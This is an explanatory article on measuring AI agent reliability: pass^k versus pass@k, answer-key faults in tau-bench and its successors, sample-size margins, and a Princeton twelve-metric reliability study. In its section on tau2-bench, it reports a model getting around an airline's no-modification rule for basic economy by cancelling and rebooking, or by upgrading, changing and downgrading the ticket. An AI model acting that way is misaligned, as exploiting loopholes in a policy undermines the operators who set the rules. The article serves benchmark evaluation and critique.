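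*AgentWorld* describes pass^8 as the chance that eight users in a row all have a good experience. That is correct only if all eight bring the same request. If they bring unrelated requests drawn at random, each user has an 80% chance of a good experience with either agent, so the chance that all eight have one is 17% for both agents.

GPT-4o's results on the retail tasks show the same effect. It averaged 61.2%, so with an equal chance on every task its pass^8 would have been 2% (0.612⁸). Its actual pass^8 was about 25%, more than ten times as high, so its failures must have been concentrated on some tasks. For example, it would get roughly these scores if it always completed a quarter of the tasks and had a 48% chance at each of the rest, though other patterns fit too. Yao and colleagues present the fall from 61% to 25% as a sign of inconsistency, which it is, but GPT-4o was also much more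 consistent than its average alone would suggest.

### Results since 2024

Newer models score higher, but the gap between succeeding once and succeeding repeatedly remains. Microsoft's *Thinkingbox* benchmark has 507 business tasks, including insurance claims, hotel bookings and staff IT requests. Like tau-bench, it has a simulated customer, company policies and a check of the final database. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports pass^20 from 20 trials of every Thinkingbox task. The table below also includes two open-weight models from Bjarnason and colleagues' study of SWE-bench Verified, with ten trials per task, and a row from *LOGIGEN* (2026), which reports results on tau2-bench, a successor to tau-bench.

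| Model | Benchmark | *k* | One trial | All *k* trials | Average to the power *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | tau-bench retail | 8 | 61.2% | about 25% | 2.0% |
| LOGIGEN-32B | tau2-bench retail | 4 | 81.6% | 56.1% | 44.3% |
| DeepSWE-preview | SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 34.4% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2 | SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 63.5% | 49.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Thinkingbox | 20 | 66.5% | 47.5% | under 0.1% |
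| Kimi K3 | Thinkingbox | 20 | 57.4% | 17.6% | under 0.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Thinkingbox | 20 | 51.7% | 10.9% | under 0.1% |

Scores with different values of *k* aren't comparable, because pass^k can only fall or stay level as *k* grows. In Thinkingbox, Claude Opus 5 leads Kimi K3 by 9 points on a single trial and by 30 points on pass^20. Opus 5 completed about 241 of the 507 tasks in all 20 trials and had an average success rate of 36% on the rest. Kimi K3 failed at least once on many more tasks, though its average success rate on those was 48%. A company that could recognise in advance which kinds of request each model completes reliably could hand far more work to Opus 5 than to Kimi K3.

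Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, completed 89% of the tasks at least once in 20 trials but only 11% in all 20, so it passed some trials and failed others on 78% of the tasks. Li and colleagues then trained it further on Thinkingbox's grades, which raised its single-trial success to 60.8%. Milletarì and Kundu compared the two versions and found no clear difference in pass@5 or pass@20, but higher estimates of pass^5 and pass^20 after the training. The training mostly made the model succeed more often on tasks it could already sometimes complete. Single-trial success alone would not have shown whether the gain came from completing new tasks or from greater consistency.

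### Which metric fits which use

**pass@k fits work where an easy, reliable check can pick out the successes.** An agent might write five versions of a program and keep one that passes a thorough set of tests. Qwen's 89% would be useful if a company could make 20 attempts, know which one was right and undo the rest. Companies usually can't do that with refunds and bookings. *BC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, leaves out pass@k because repeated retries don't match how its designers expect people to use the agents.

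A company that retries an agent until a check accepts the result can still end up with bad work if the check is imperfect. Suppose the agent succeeds on 20% of attempts, and the check accepts all good work and 10% of bad work. Out of 100 attempts, the check accepts 20 good results and 8 bad ones, so 29% of the accepted results are bad. Pass@k doesn't reflect these errors, because it counts a task as a success if at least one attempt is good.

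Retries also cost money. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends dividing the total cost, including failed attempts, recovery and human review, by the number of successes. If each attempt costs $1 to run and $5 to review, and half the attempts succeed, each success costs $12.

**Single-trial success estimates the share of customers an agent will serve well**, provided the benchmark's mix of requests is similar to theirs. With GPT-4o's 61%, a shop should expect about 61 customers in 100 to get proper service, and the pass^8 of 25% doesn't lower that number.

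pass^k is the right measure when the same request keeps coming back and every failure matters. A company might run the same payroll procedure each week, or a shop might want everyone who returns a faulty kettle to get the same treatment. The value of *k* should then match the number of repetitions that matters to the company. Benchmark designers usually choose it to suit their budget instead, so a deployer may need to recalculate. At 99% per attempt, pass^8 is 92%, but the chance of getting through a year of weekly payrolls without a failure is only 59%.

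### Do repeated attempts make the same mistake?

When an agent fails the same task in several trials, it might make the same error each time or different ones. Running the agent twice and comparing the results won't catch an error that occurs in both runs, because the results will agree.

Some evidence comes from Toloka, a company that sells data and evaluations to AI developers. De la Gueronniere (2026), in *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, analyses over 75,000 trials by 18 models on about 1,000 private business tasks. The best model, GPT-5.5, completed 52% of tasks in all five trials. When a GPT or Claude model passed a task in some trials but failed it at least twice, every failed trial had the same wrong value in the same database field about 74% of the time. For weaker open-weight models, the share was closer to half.

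The 74% is hard to interpret without knowing how many wrong values were possible. In the post's main example, a guest complains that a rental property had two bedrooms instead of three. GPT-5.5 refunds $313 in all five trials, but records it correctly as a full refund in three and incorrectly as a partial refund in two. If "full" and "partial" are the only choices, the two failures had to match because the field has only one wrong value. A fair comparison would set the 74% against how often failures would match by chance, given the options in each field. De la Gueronniere makes this kind of comparison between different models, but not between trials of the same model.

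A majority vote over the five trials in the post's own example gives the correct answer, although the post also concludes that retries and majority voting don't fix such errors. Voting fails when the agent is wrong more often than right, and retries don't help if nobody can tell which attempt succeeded. The agent's chance of success on its next attempt is the same whether or not its failures resemble each other.

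When Toloka compared older and newer versions of the same models, the newer version succeeded every time on 16% to 49% of the tasks that the older one had completed only sometimes, but on only 1% to 7% of the tasks that the older one had failed in all five trials. A deployer therefore shouldn't count on the next release to handle a request that the current agent always fails.

### What pass^k leaves out

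Like single-trial success, pass^k doesn't measure how severe a failure is. With eight trials per task, pass^8 is zero both for an agent that succeeds seven times and for one that never succeeds. A shop might prefer the second agent because its failures are predictable. Milletarì and Kundu recommend reporting single-trial success, pass@k and pass^k together, which would distinguish these two agents but still wouldn't measure how much harm a failure does.

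*SEATauBench* (2026) divides pass^k by single-trial success to isolate consistency, but this only partly works because the ratio also depends on capability. With *k* = 3, an agent with a 50% chance of success on every task gets a ratio of 25%, and one with a 90% chance gets 81%. Both are equally steady across tasks, so the ratios differ only because the second agent is more capable.

Another limitation is that the trials repeat one situation. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent gets the same issue text each time. On tau-bench, the simulated customer words its messages differently in each trial, but the facts, the goal and the customer's character stay the same. Li and colleagues note that Thinkingbox's customers are always cooperative and never misremember a detail or change their minds. Real customers do both, so an agent's pass^k on these benchmarks is probably higher than its consistency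 with real customers.

Because the simulated customer's wording also varies between trials, pass^k doesn't measure the agent alone. Yao and colleagues ran the agent at temperature 0 and the customer at 1, so much of the difference between trials may have started with the customer. They reviewed 50 failed airline trials and blamed the customer for only one. The customer therefore rarely broke its instructions, but they didn't measure how often wording that followed the instructions still affected whether the agent passed. This effect hardly matters to a company deploying the agent, since real customers vary too, but it matters more to a developer who wants to know whether the model itself is erratic.

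pass^k also can't distinguish a task the agent always gets wrong from a task with a wrong answer key, since both score zero. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on data analysis, has a group of tasks where 11 of 13 agents never made every decision correctly in all three attempts at any task. The best agent managed it on 11% of them. This could be a real weakness that most models share, or a fault in the tasks, and more trials won't settle which. Toloka's data leave the same doubt. When models from different companies failed the same task, they shared at least one identical error 74% of the time, compared with 32% when the two models' failures came from unrelated tasks. Similar training could cause this, but so could an ambiguous policy or a wrong key. At least one trial passed on 97% of the tasks, so few of them are impossible, but an agent can also match a wrong key by making a mistake.

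Someone has to read a benchmark's tasks to find out whether they are faulty. Princeton's *Benchmark* page lists known faults in 24 of tau-bench's 50 original airline tasks.

### How many tasks, and how many trials

Running more trials of each task reduces the error that comes from luck in the trials, but not the error from a benchmark that happens to contain unusually easy or hard tasks. Milletarì and Kundu write the variance of an average score as

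variance = *v*/*M* + *w*/(*N* × *M*)

where *M* is the number of tasks, *N* is the number of trials per task, *v* is the variance of the success rates across tasks, and *w* is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), the variance of a single trial. However large *N* becomes, *v*/*M* remains.

If success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the formula gives these margins of error:

| Tasks | Trials per task | Total trials | 95% margin of error |
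|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | ±14 points |
| 50 | 8 | 400 | ±9 points |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | ±8 points |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | ±5 points |

Running 400 tasks once each gives a much more precise average success rate than running 50 tasks eight times each, although both take 400 trials. But you can't estimate pass^k from single trials, because it requires at least *k* trials of each task. A benchmark that reports both measures needs many tasks and many trials of each, as Thinkingbox has. With only 50 tasks and eight trials of each, a pass^8 of 25% has a margin of error of about 12 points either way.

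These margins apply to conclusions about similar tasks outside the benchmark, and they assume that the benchmark's tasks are a random sample of them. An evaluator who cares only about the 50 tasks themselves can make the error as small as desired by running more trials. When two agents attempt the same tasks, some of the error from the choice of tasks cancels out of the difference between their scores, but luck in the trials still affects that difference. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their setups ten times on SWE-bench Verified, and the highest and lowest scores for the same setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. They calculate that reliably detecting a 2-point improvement on its 500 tasks takes about nine full runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36.

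Ruling out rare failures takes far more trials. If an agent fails 1% of the time, its chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at 299 trials. An evaluator therefore needs about 300 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is under 1%. More generally, after *n* trials without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. If one trial fails, the requirement rises to about 470 trials.

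By this standard, a perfect benchmark record shows very little about any one task. Eight successes out of eight are compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%, and 20 out of 20 with up to 14%. The usual standard error formula doesn't reflect this uncertainty, because it gives zero when every trial succeeds.

The 300 trials can be 300 different requests drawn at random from those a shop receives. Success on all of them would show that the agent fails on fewer than 1% of requests overall, but it could still fail every time on a rare kind of request. Testing each kind separately is expensive. In 2024, a tau-bench retail trial with GPT-4o cost about 61 cents, including the simulated customer, so 300 trials of each of the 115 tasks would have cost about $21,000. For unsupervised high-stakes work, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan set a bar that ranges from a failure rate of 0.1% down to 0.001%.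 Showing a rate under 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing one under 0.001% would take about 300,000.

A shop that gets 1,000 requests a day handles 3,000 in three days, so real use can provide a larger sample than a benchmark can. But production requests come with no answer key, so a wrong refund counts as a success until someone notices it.

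## tau-bench's faulty tasks, its repair and its successors

Benchmark tasks, unlike production requests, come with an answer key, but tau-bench's key was often wrong. Amazon researchers corrected 24 of its 50 airline tasks and estimated that the faults had limited scores to about 70%. Sierra has since repaired the benchmark and added harder tasks, in which agents answer phone calls or search a bank's internal documents. The best score on the banking tasks rose from about 25% in March 2026 to about 50% by December.

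### Wrong answers in the key

Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, reviewed every airline and retail task and released a corrected set called tau-Bench Verified.

In one airline task, a customer complains about a delayed flight. The policy lets the agent issue a compensation certificate only after the customer changes or cancels the reservation. This customer doesn't want to do either, so the agent should check the facts and issue nothing. The original answer key required a $150 certificate, so an agent that followed the policy failed.

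In one retail task, a customer wants to exchange an item for the cheapest available version. The shop's policy allows exchanges only for a different option of the same product, but the answer key listed an exchange of the item for itself.

Another 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 retail tasks had vague instructions. For example, a simulated customer asks to pay with "the credit card" when there are two on file, and the grader accepts only one. Even if the agent asks which card to use, it fails unless the customer picks the one the grader accepts.

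Cuadron and colleagues estimate that the highest achievable score is roughly 70% on airline tasks and 92% on retail. The airline figure would be 52% if all 24 faulty tasks were impossible to pass, but some of the faults were harmless. Several corrections only remove a search or a calculation from the answer key, or allow the same steps in another order. The grader compares final databases, so these differences would rarely have made an agent fail. Princeton offers a version without the 24 airline tasks it lists as faulty, which leaves 26.

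The corrections raised all three models' scores, averaged over three runs:

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |

GPT-5 went from last to first on the airline tasks after they were corrected. With so few tasks, the original six-point spread between the models could easily be chance, but GPT-5's new 20-point lead over Qwen probably isn't. Some of the rise may come from clearer instructions, which make a task easier as well as fairer.

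The faults also distorted a test of SABER, the safeguard that is the paper's main subject. SABER reminds the agent of the rules before any step that changes a record, and has the customer confirm the change. For GPT-5, it added 17.3 points on the original airline tasks but only 3.1 on the corrected ones. For Claude Sonnet 4, it added 4.7 points on the original tasks and 8.2 on the corrected ones. A company using the original tasks to decide whether the extra confirmations are worth its customers' time could have drawn the wrong conclusion about either model.

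### Passing by doing nothing

Zhu and colleagues developed the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to find flaws in how benchmarks set up and grade tasks. Using it on tau-bench, they found that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, while a working agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. The empty-response agent passed 6% of the retail tasks.

An agent that does nothing passes some tasks because the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the correct outcome is an unchanged database. An agent that sent every customer to a human would pass these tasks too. OpenRouter, which sells access to many developers' models, explains on its page for the *τ-bench* airline tasks that each task also includes statements such as "agent should refuse the cancellation", but the grader never checks them.

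The consistency metric, pass^k, makes the problem worse. A do-nothing agent behaves the same way every time, so it scores 38% at every *k*, while a working agent's score usually falls as *k* grows.

Correcting the answer key doesn't stop an agent that does nothing from passing many tasks. In Cuadron and colleagues' list, four airline tasks no longer require a change to the database, and four others now do. A do-nothing agent should therefore still pass about 19 of the 50 tasks. An agent that passes those 19 and scores 80% overall has completed 21 of the 31 tasks that require it to do something, or 68%. Benchmark builders could report that figure separately, because a company that wants an agent to handle bookings will care about it more than the overall score.

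### A route the key did not foresee

Sierra's tau2-bench, released in 2025, kept the airline and retail tasks, faults included. Some of the airline tasks involve basic economy, the cheapest fare, which the policy says customers can't modify. When a customer asks to change such a flight, the key expects the agent to refuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that the model found two ways around the rule:

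- It cancelled the reservation and made a new one with the dates the customer wanted, on the grounds that neither step was a modification.
- It upgraded the ticket to a higher class, which the policy allows, and then changed the flight, which the policy allows for that class. In some cases it then moved the customer back down.

The model wrote in its reasoning that the second route "would be within policy". In another case, where a simulated customer had to travel after a death in the family, the model wrote "This is heartbreaking". The grader failed these trials because the agent had changed the database.

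Anthropic corrected the airline tasks, including how they handle these loopholes, and sent the fixes to Sierra. Opus 4.5's score rose from 70.1% to 87.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 70% to 77.4%. Both original scores were almost exactly at the ceiling that Cuadron and colleagues estimated. Anthropic fixed other faults at the same time, so the rise doesn't show how much the loopholes alone had lowered Opus 4.5's score.

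Whether a deployer should count the upgrade as a success depends on the rule's purpose. If the airline restricts basic economy so that customers pay more for flexibility, a customer who upgrades to economy and then changes the flight has paid for that flexibility, as the airline intended. But if the agent then downgrades the ticket and refunds the difference, the customer gets the flexibility for free, which the airline would surely count as a failure. Cancelling and rebooking is easier to defend when the ticket qualifies for cancellation, for instance because it was booked less than 24 hours ago. If it doesn't qualify, the cancellation itself breaks the policy.

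Anthropic and the Amazon researchers disagree about the upgrade. Anthropic calls the result "an outcome the policy was designed to prevent". The Amazon researchers, Cuadron and colleagues, read the policy as telling the agent to upgrade a basic economy ticket before changing it, and their corrected answer key for one task accepts this. When careful readers interpret a policy differently, the grade depends mostly on which interpretation the key's writer preferred.

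A deployer should probably record the first such case as a fault in the policy and treat any repeat as a failure. A human employee who noticed the gap might ask a manager before using it, but an agent could offer it to every customer with the same request, and the airline might find out only from its revenue figures. The gap is easy to fix, as Anthropic found that the behaviour stopped when the policy explicitly ruled out every path to a modification. Anthropic also advises against using the original airline tasks to compare models or to measure how well they follow policies.

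### Telecom, where the customer acts too

tau2-bench also added a telecom setting, in which the simulated customer has tools as well. The agent might be able to see the customer's account, for example, while only the customer can restart the phone or read out what is on its screen. The agent has to diagnose the fault from what the customer reports and explain each step.

Scores on these tasks rose quickly. Anthropic's went from 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 98% for Sonnet 4.5. In 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first among 30 models on LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* leaderboard with 99.3%, which is an average of less than one failure per run of 114 tasks. Part of Sonnet 4.5's improvement came from instructions Anthropic had added to stop the simulated customer from ending the conversation incorrectly.

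An agent with a score this high can still fail often enough to matter in production. By the 3/*n* rule from the previous section, even an agent that fails none of 114 tasks could have a failure rate of about 2.6% on similar requests.

In June, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that combines benchmark scores into an index of model ability, replaced the telecom tasks with Sierra's new banking tasks because harder tasks separate the leading models better.

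### Repairs and phone calls

Those banking tasks were part of the third version of *τ-bench*, called tau3-bench, which Sierra released in March 2026. The release notes in the *τ-bench* code repository list more than 75 task fixes. Sierra removed incorrect actions from the answer key, clarified ambiguous instructions and fixed impossible constraints. It credits the Amazon audit for many of the changes and also used fixes that Anthropic had submitted.

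The release also included tau-Voice, which turns the customer-service tasks into live phone calls. The simulated caller may have an accent, call from a noisy café and interrupt the agent, and the compressed phone line sometimes drops part of a sentence. Text agents complete about 85% of the tasks when they reason before answering and about 54% when they don't. Sierra tested voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI, which completed 31% to 51% of the tasks with clean audio and 26% to 38% under realistic conditions.

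The fairest comparison is with the 54%, and the voice agents still scored at least 16 points lower than that on realistic calls. Many failures began when the agent tried to confirm the caller's identity. If it misheard one letter of a name or email address, it couldn't find the account and the rest of the task failed. A company that plans to put an agent on its phone line therefore shouldn't rely on the text score.

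### tau-Knowledge: finding the rules first

The original tau-bench gives the agent its policy and tools at the start, while *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) makes the agent search for them. Its 97 tasks are set at a fictional bank with 698 internal documents. An average task requires 9.5 tool calls and information from 18.6 documents. The agent can learn about 51 of the tools only from these documents.

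In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a bank card. The rules for that card, combined with its transaction history, require the agent to cancel it instead, so an agent that does what the customer asks will fail.

The best agent at launch, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of the tasks on a single trial. Poor searching was only part of the problem, because when Shi and colleagues gave agents the necessary documents directly, the best score, from Claude Opus 4.5, was still 39.7%. Most failures in that test must have come from misreading the rules, combining them wrongly or acting on them incorrectly.

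A few months later, Sierra's *τ-knowledge* post reported better results for GPT-5.5. The percentages fit four trials of each task, or 388 trials per model, which makes it possible to work out where the extra successes came from:

| | GPT-5.2, at launch | GPT-5.5, later |
|---|---|---|
| Single-trial success (pass^1) | 25.5% | 37.4% |
| All four trials (pass^4) | 9.3% | 20.6% |
| pass^4 divided by pass^1 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
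| Trials passed | 99 | 145 |
| – on tasks passed all four times | 36 | 80 |
| – on tasks passed one to three times | 63 | 65 |

The ratio of pass^4 to pass^1 is the chance that an agent that has completed a task once will complete it on the next three tries. It rose from 36% for GPT-5.2 to 55% for GPT-5.5. The ratio also tends to rise with capability, so it doesn't measure consistency alone. GPT-5.5 passed 46 more trials than GPT-5.2, and tasks passed every time account for 44 of the 46. It completes more tasks reliably, but the number of successes it can't reliably repeat is about the same as GPT-5.2's.

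That comparison is imperfect because GPT-5.5 ran at a higher reasoning setting and could choose between several search methods. With only 97 tasks, the rise of 0.19 in the ratio also has a margin of error of roughly 0.2. Sierra points out that pass^4 more than doubled from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.2 did not have the best pass^4 at launch. The best was 13.4%, so the top figure rose by about half.

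Scores have kept rising. On December 1, 2026, Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* page listed Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%, Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. All three scores are higher than the best result at the benchmark's launch for an agent given the right documents. Artificial Analysis runs its own tests, so the rise since Sierra's results may partly reflect a different setup.

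tau-Knowledge needed repairs too, although its builders had been careful. Two people who had not helped write the tasks checked each one and worked through at least one valid solution by hand. Even so, in August Artificial Analysis adopted updated tasks and a new grader from Sierra, because the old grader had misjudged some trials in which the agent recovered from a setback. In September, Artificial Analysis dropped the banking tasks from its index after less than three months and replaced them with AutomationBench, a set of business tasks that it keeps private.

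### Why label errors matter most near the ceiling

Because false fails cost strong agents the most, a wrong answer key can cause most of the failures of an agent near the ceiling. Suppose that 8% of tasks have a key that rejects all correct work, in line with the retail ceiling of 92%:

| True success rate | Score | Share of failures caused by the key |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55.2% | 11% |
| 90% | 82.8% | 42% |
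| 95% | 87.4% | 60% |
| 99% | 91.1% | 89% |

An agent that improves from 95% to 99% makes four-fifths fewer mistakes, but its measured score rises by less than four points. A shop that took the 91.1% score literally would expect about one failure in 11 requests, when the true rate is one in 100. Vendrow and colleagues warn against the opposite mistake of blaming the answer key for every failure. A developer who dismisses the last 9% as noise won't look for the 1% that are real failures.

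Correcting the answer key helps, but the correction has to be very thorough. If reviewers found three-quarters of the errors, 2% of tasks would still have a wrong key, and these would cause two-thirds of the 99% agent's failures. Measuring a failure rate of one in 1,000 requires a share of wrong keys well below that. No version of tau-bench has enough tasks to show that it meets this standard.

Graders can also reject correct work when the answer key is right. In one airline task, the agent has to tell the customer how much money a change has saved. According to OpenRouter, the grader requires the exact text "23553" and fails an agent that says "$23,552.50". The simulated customer can also spoil a trial by ending the conversation too early.

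### What a saturated test is still good for

OpenRouter runs the corrected airline tasks continuously, but it doesn't use them to find the best model. On November 20, 2026, GPT-5.1, a model about a year old, led with 80.0%, and the top 25 entries were within 3.5 points of each other. With an old model in the lead and scores this close, the test probably no longer measures what makes newer models better, though OpenRouter sees room for improvement in the remaining 20%.

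OpenRouter uses the test to compare providers, the companies that host a model on their own computers. Oliva (2026) explains in *Auto Exacto*, a post on OpenRouter's blog, that customers often get different results from different providers of the same open-weight model, especially in the first weeks after its release. The usual cause is a fault in the software that turns the model's output into tool calls.

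The test suits this purpose because the model, tasks, simulated customer and grader are the same for every provider. A wrong answer key lowers every provider's score by about the same amount, so a clear difference in scores suggests a difference in how the providers run the model.

OpenRouter's technical guide, *Auto Exacto*, describes how the company acts on the scores. For each model, OpenRouter takes the median of the providers' scores over roughly the first three weeks of testing. If a provider's recent score falls more than two standard deviations below that median, OpenRouter sends tool-using requests to other providers first. It also considers each provider's speed, its score on a second benchmark and how often its tool calls are malformed. In March 2026, Oliva reported that the new routing had raised DeepSeek V3.2's score on the airline tasks from 69% to 74%, with no change to the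 model.

A company can use a saturated test in the same way whenever it changes its provider, prompts or model version. If an agent that usually scores 99% on the telecom tasks drops to 90%, it has failed about 11 tasks instead of one, and something has almost certainly broken. But about nine in ten runs of the 114 tasks would miss a fault that affects only one request in 1,000.

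## A twelve-metric test of whether reliability follows accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested whether agents become more reliable as their accuracy (single-trial success) improves. They used twelve metrics to measure their four dimensions of reliability (consistency, robustness, predictability and safety) in 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026. Accuracy rose steeply over that period, while the overall reliability score rose only a little. The researchers conclude that developers need to work on reliability separately from accuracy. Part of the gap, though, comes from how the researchers constructed the score.

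### The experiment

The study uses two benchmarks. One is the set of 26 tau-bench airline tasks without known faults. The other is GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require an agent to search the web, read files and reason in several steps. The models come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and each benchmark has a single scaffold. Each agent faces several tests:

- **Repeats.** The agent attempts every task five times under the same conditions.
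- **Paraphrases.** GPT-4o rewrites each task in five ways, imitating a hurried user who makes typos and abbreviates words. On tau-bench, the simulated customer also writes in this style.
- **Faults.** Each tool call has a 20% chance of running into a problem such as a timeout or a server error.
- **Altered tools.** Names and formats change, but the information doesn't. For example, `flight_number` becomes `flightNumber`, and 14:00 becomes 2:00 PM.
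- **Confidence.** After finishing, the agent rates from 0 to 100 how sure it is that it succeeded.
- **Rule-breaking.** GPT-4o reads the record of each attempt and looks for violations, such as a wrong refund or a skipped identity check.

The fault test makes 20% of calls fail at first, but the agent sees few of these failures. In the paper's pseudocode, the software retries a faulty call up to three times before the agent sees an error, and the retries work with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three fail only 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so the agent sees an error on about 2% of its calls. In a task with ten calls, it has roughly a one in five chance of seeing any error.

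### The twelve metrics

Every metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. In the table, *p* is the share of runs in which the agent completes a given task, *c* is its stated confidence from 0 to 1, and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | average of (2*p* − 1)² over tasks |
| | Mix of actions | 1 − average difference between runs in how often each type of action occurs |
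| | Order of actions | 1 − average share of steps to edit to turn one run's sequence into another's |
| | Resources | exp(−*V*), where *V* is the standard deviation of cost, time and so on, divided by the mean |
| Robustness | Faults, altered tools, paraphrases (three metrics) | accuracy under the change ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
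| | Discrimination | share of success–failure pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success |
| | Brier score | 1 − average of (*c* − *y*)² |
| Safety | Compliance | share of tasks with no violation |
| | Harm | 1 − average severity of the worst violation, where there was one |

Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. Suppose an agent completes 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence every time. Its calibration is perfect, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which results to check. Another agent might report 95% after its successes and 90% after its failures. It is badly overconfident, but its confidence still separates failures from successes, so a company could catch the failures by having a person check the less confident results.

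The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers keep safety separate so that good average behaviour doesn't hide rare disasters. The weights inside each dimension can be inferred from the published scores. Predictability is just the Brier score. Consistency gives equal weight to outcomes, actions and resources, so whether an agent gets the same result each time makes up only a ninth of overall reliability, the same share as how much its resource use varies.

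### Failing every time counts as consistent

Outcome consistency measures how far a task's success rate is from 50%, in either direction. This makes it very different from pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts succeed:

| Chance of success on a task | Outcome consistency | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 100% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 59% |
| 50% | 0 | 3% |
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.001% |
| 0% | 1 | 0% |

The metric distinguishes Agents A and B from the first section, as the researchers wanted. Agent A, which fails only on one kind of request, scores 1, while Agent B, which fails at random, scores 0.64. But an agent that fails every request also scores 1.

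The formula in the February 2026 preprint overestimated how much the results varied, so any task with both successes and failures scored zero. An agent that passed four runs out of five looked as inconsistent as one that passed two or three. Four readers independently spotted the error. Under the corrected formula, an agent that passes four runs out of five scores 0.36.

The new formula still scores erratic agents too high when there are few runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success should score 0, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average, because four or five of the results often match by chance. With three runs, the average is 0.33. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, the team chose to describe the runs it observed instead of estimating the underlying rate. A deployer would want the estimate, because they need to know how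 the agent is likely to perform on future runs.

### What the scores show

Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, averaged 16.7% accuracy across the two benchmarks and scored 0.69 on reliability. Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026, averaged 80.0% and scored 0.85 on reliability. The highest reliability score of any agent was 0.87.

Reliability gains are smaller on GAIA than on tau-bench. According to Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google, accuracy on GAIA rose from 52.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but reliability rose only from 0.78 to 0.82. On tau-bench, accuracy rose from 71.8% to 82.1% and reliability from 0.81 to 0.86. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that consistent behavior is easier on tau-bench, where the agent chooses from a short list of tools, than on the open web.

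Outcome consistency has improved little on tau-bench, but the tasks behind the scores give a different impression. The dashboard's tau-bench figures fit three runs per task, not the five in the paper. With three runs, *p* can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which makes it possible to work out how many of the 26 tasks an agent completed every time, sometimes or never. The table does this for three models, using the pages *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*:

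| | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Tasks completed every time | 1–3 | 12–13 | 18–19 |
| Tasks completed sometimes | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Tasks never completed | 16–18 | 7–8 | 2–3 |

From Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, most of the tasks that changed went from "never" to "every time", two results that get the same outcome consistency score. pass^3 rose from at most 12% to at least 69%. Claude 3 Haiku was inconsistent on 7 of the 8 to 10 tasks it could complete at all, and GPT-5.5 on 5 of 23 or 24. A company deciding how much work to give a model would call that a large gain in reliability. With so few tasks, though, moving one task into or out of the "sometimes" row changes outcome consistency by 0.03, which is the whole difference between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

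The same feature of the formula complicates another finding, that smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they know more ways to solve a problem. That may be true, but smaller models also fail more often, and a model that fails a question on every run gets the maximum consistency score for it. On GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku answered only 12.9% of the questions correctly, yet its outcome consistency of 0.84 tied for the highest of the 15 agents. A fairer test would compare a smaller and a larger model only on questions that both sometimes answer correctly.

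**Agents cope with faults better than with rewording.** Most score close to 1 for faults and altered tools, though they rarely encountered faults. Scores for paraphrases vary much more, from 0.66 to 1.00 in Princeton's GAIA results. The agent with the highest overall reliability on GAIA scored only 0.77, meaning its accuracy dropped from 68.5% to about 53% when the questions were reworded in a casual style. Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, also found on three other agent benchmarks that small changes to a task can make an agent's strategy collapse even when it has the knowledge to succeed.

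On tau-bench, most leading models do nearly as well when requests are reworded. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because the small number of valid actions limits the damage from misreading a request, whereas on GAIA a misreading can send an agent down an entirely different line of research. If they are right, robustness in a customer-service test is weak evidence that an agent will be robust in open-ended work.

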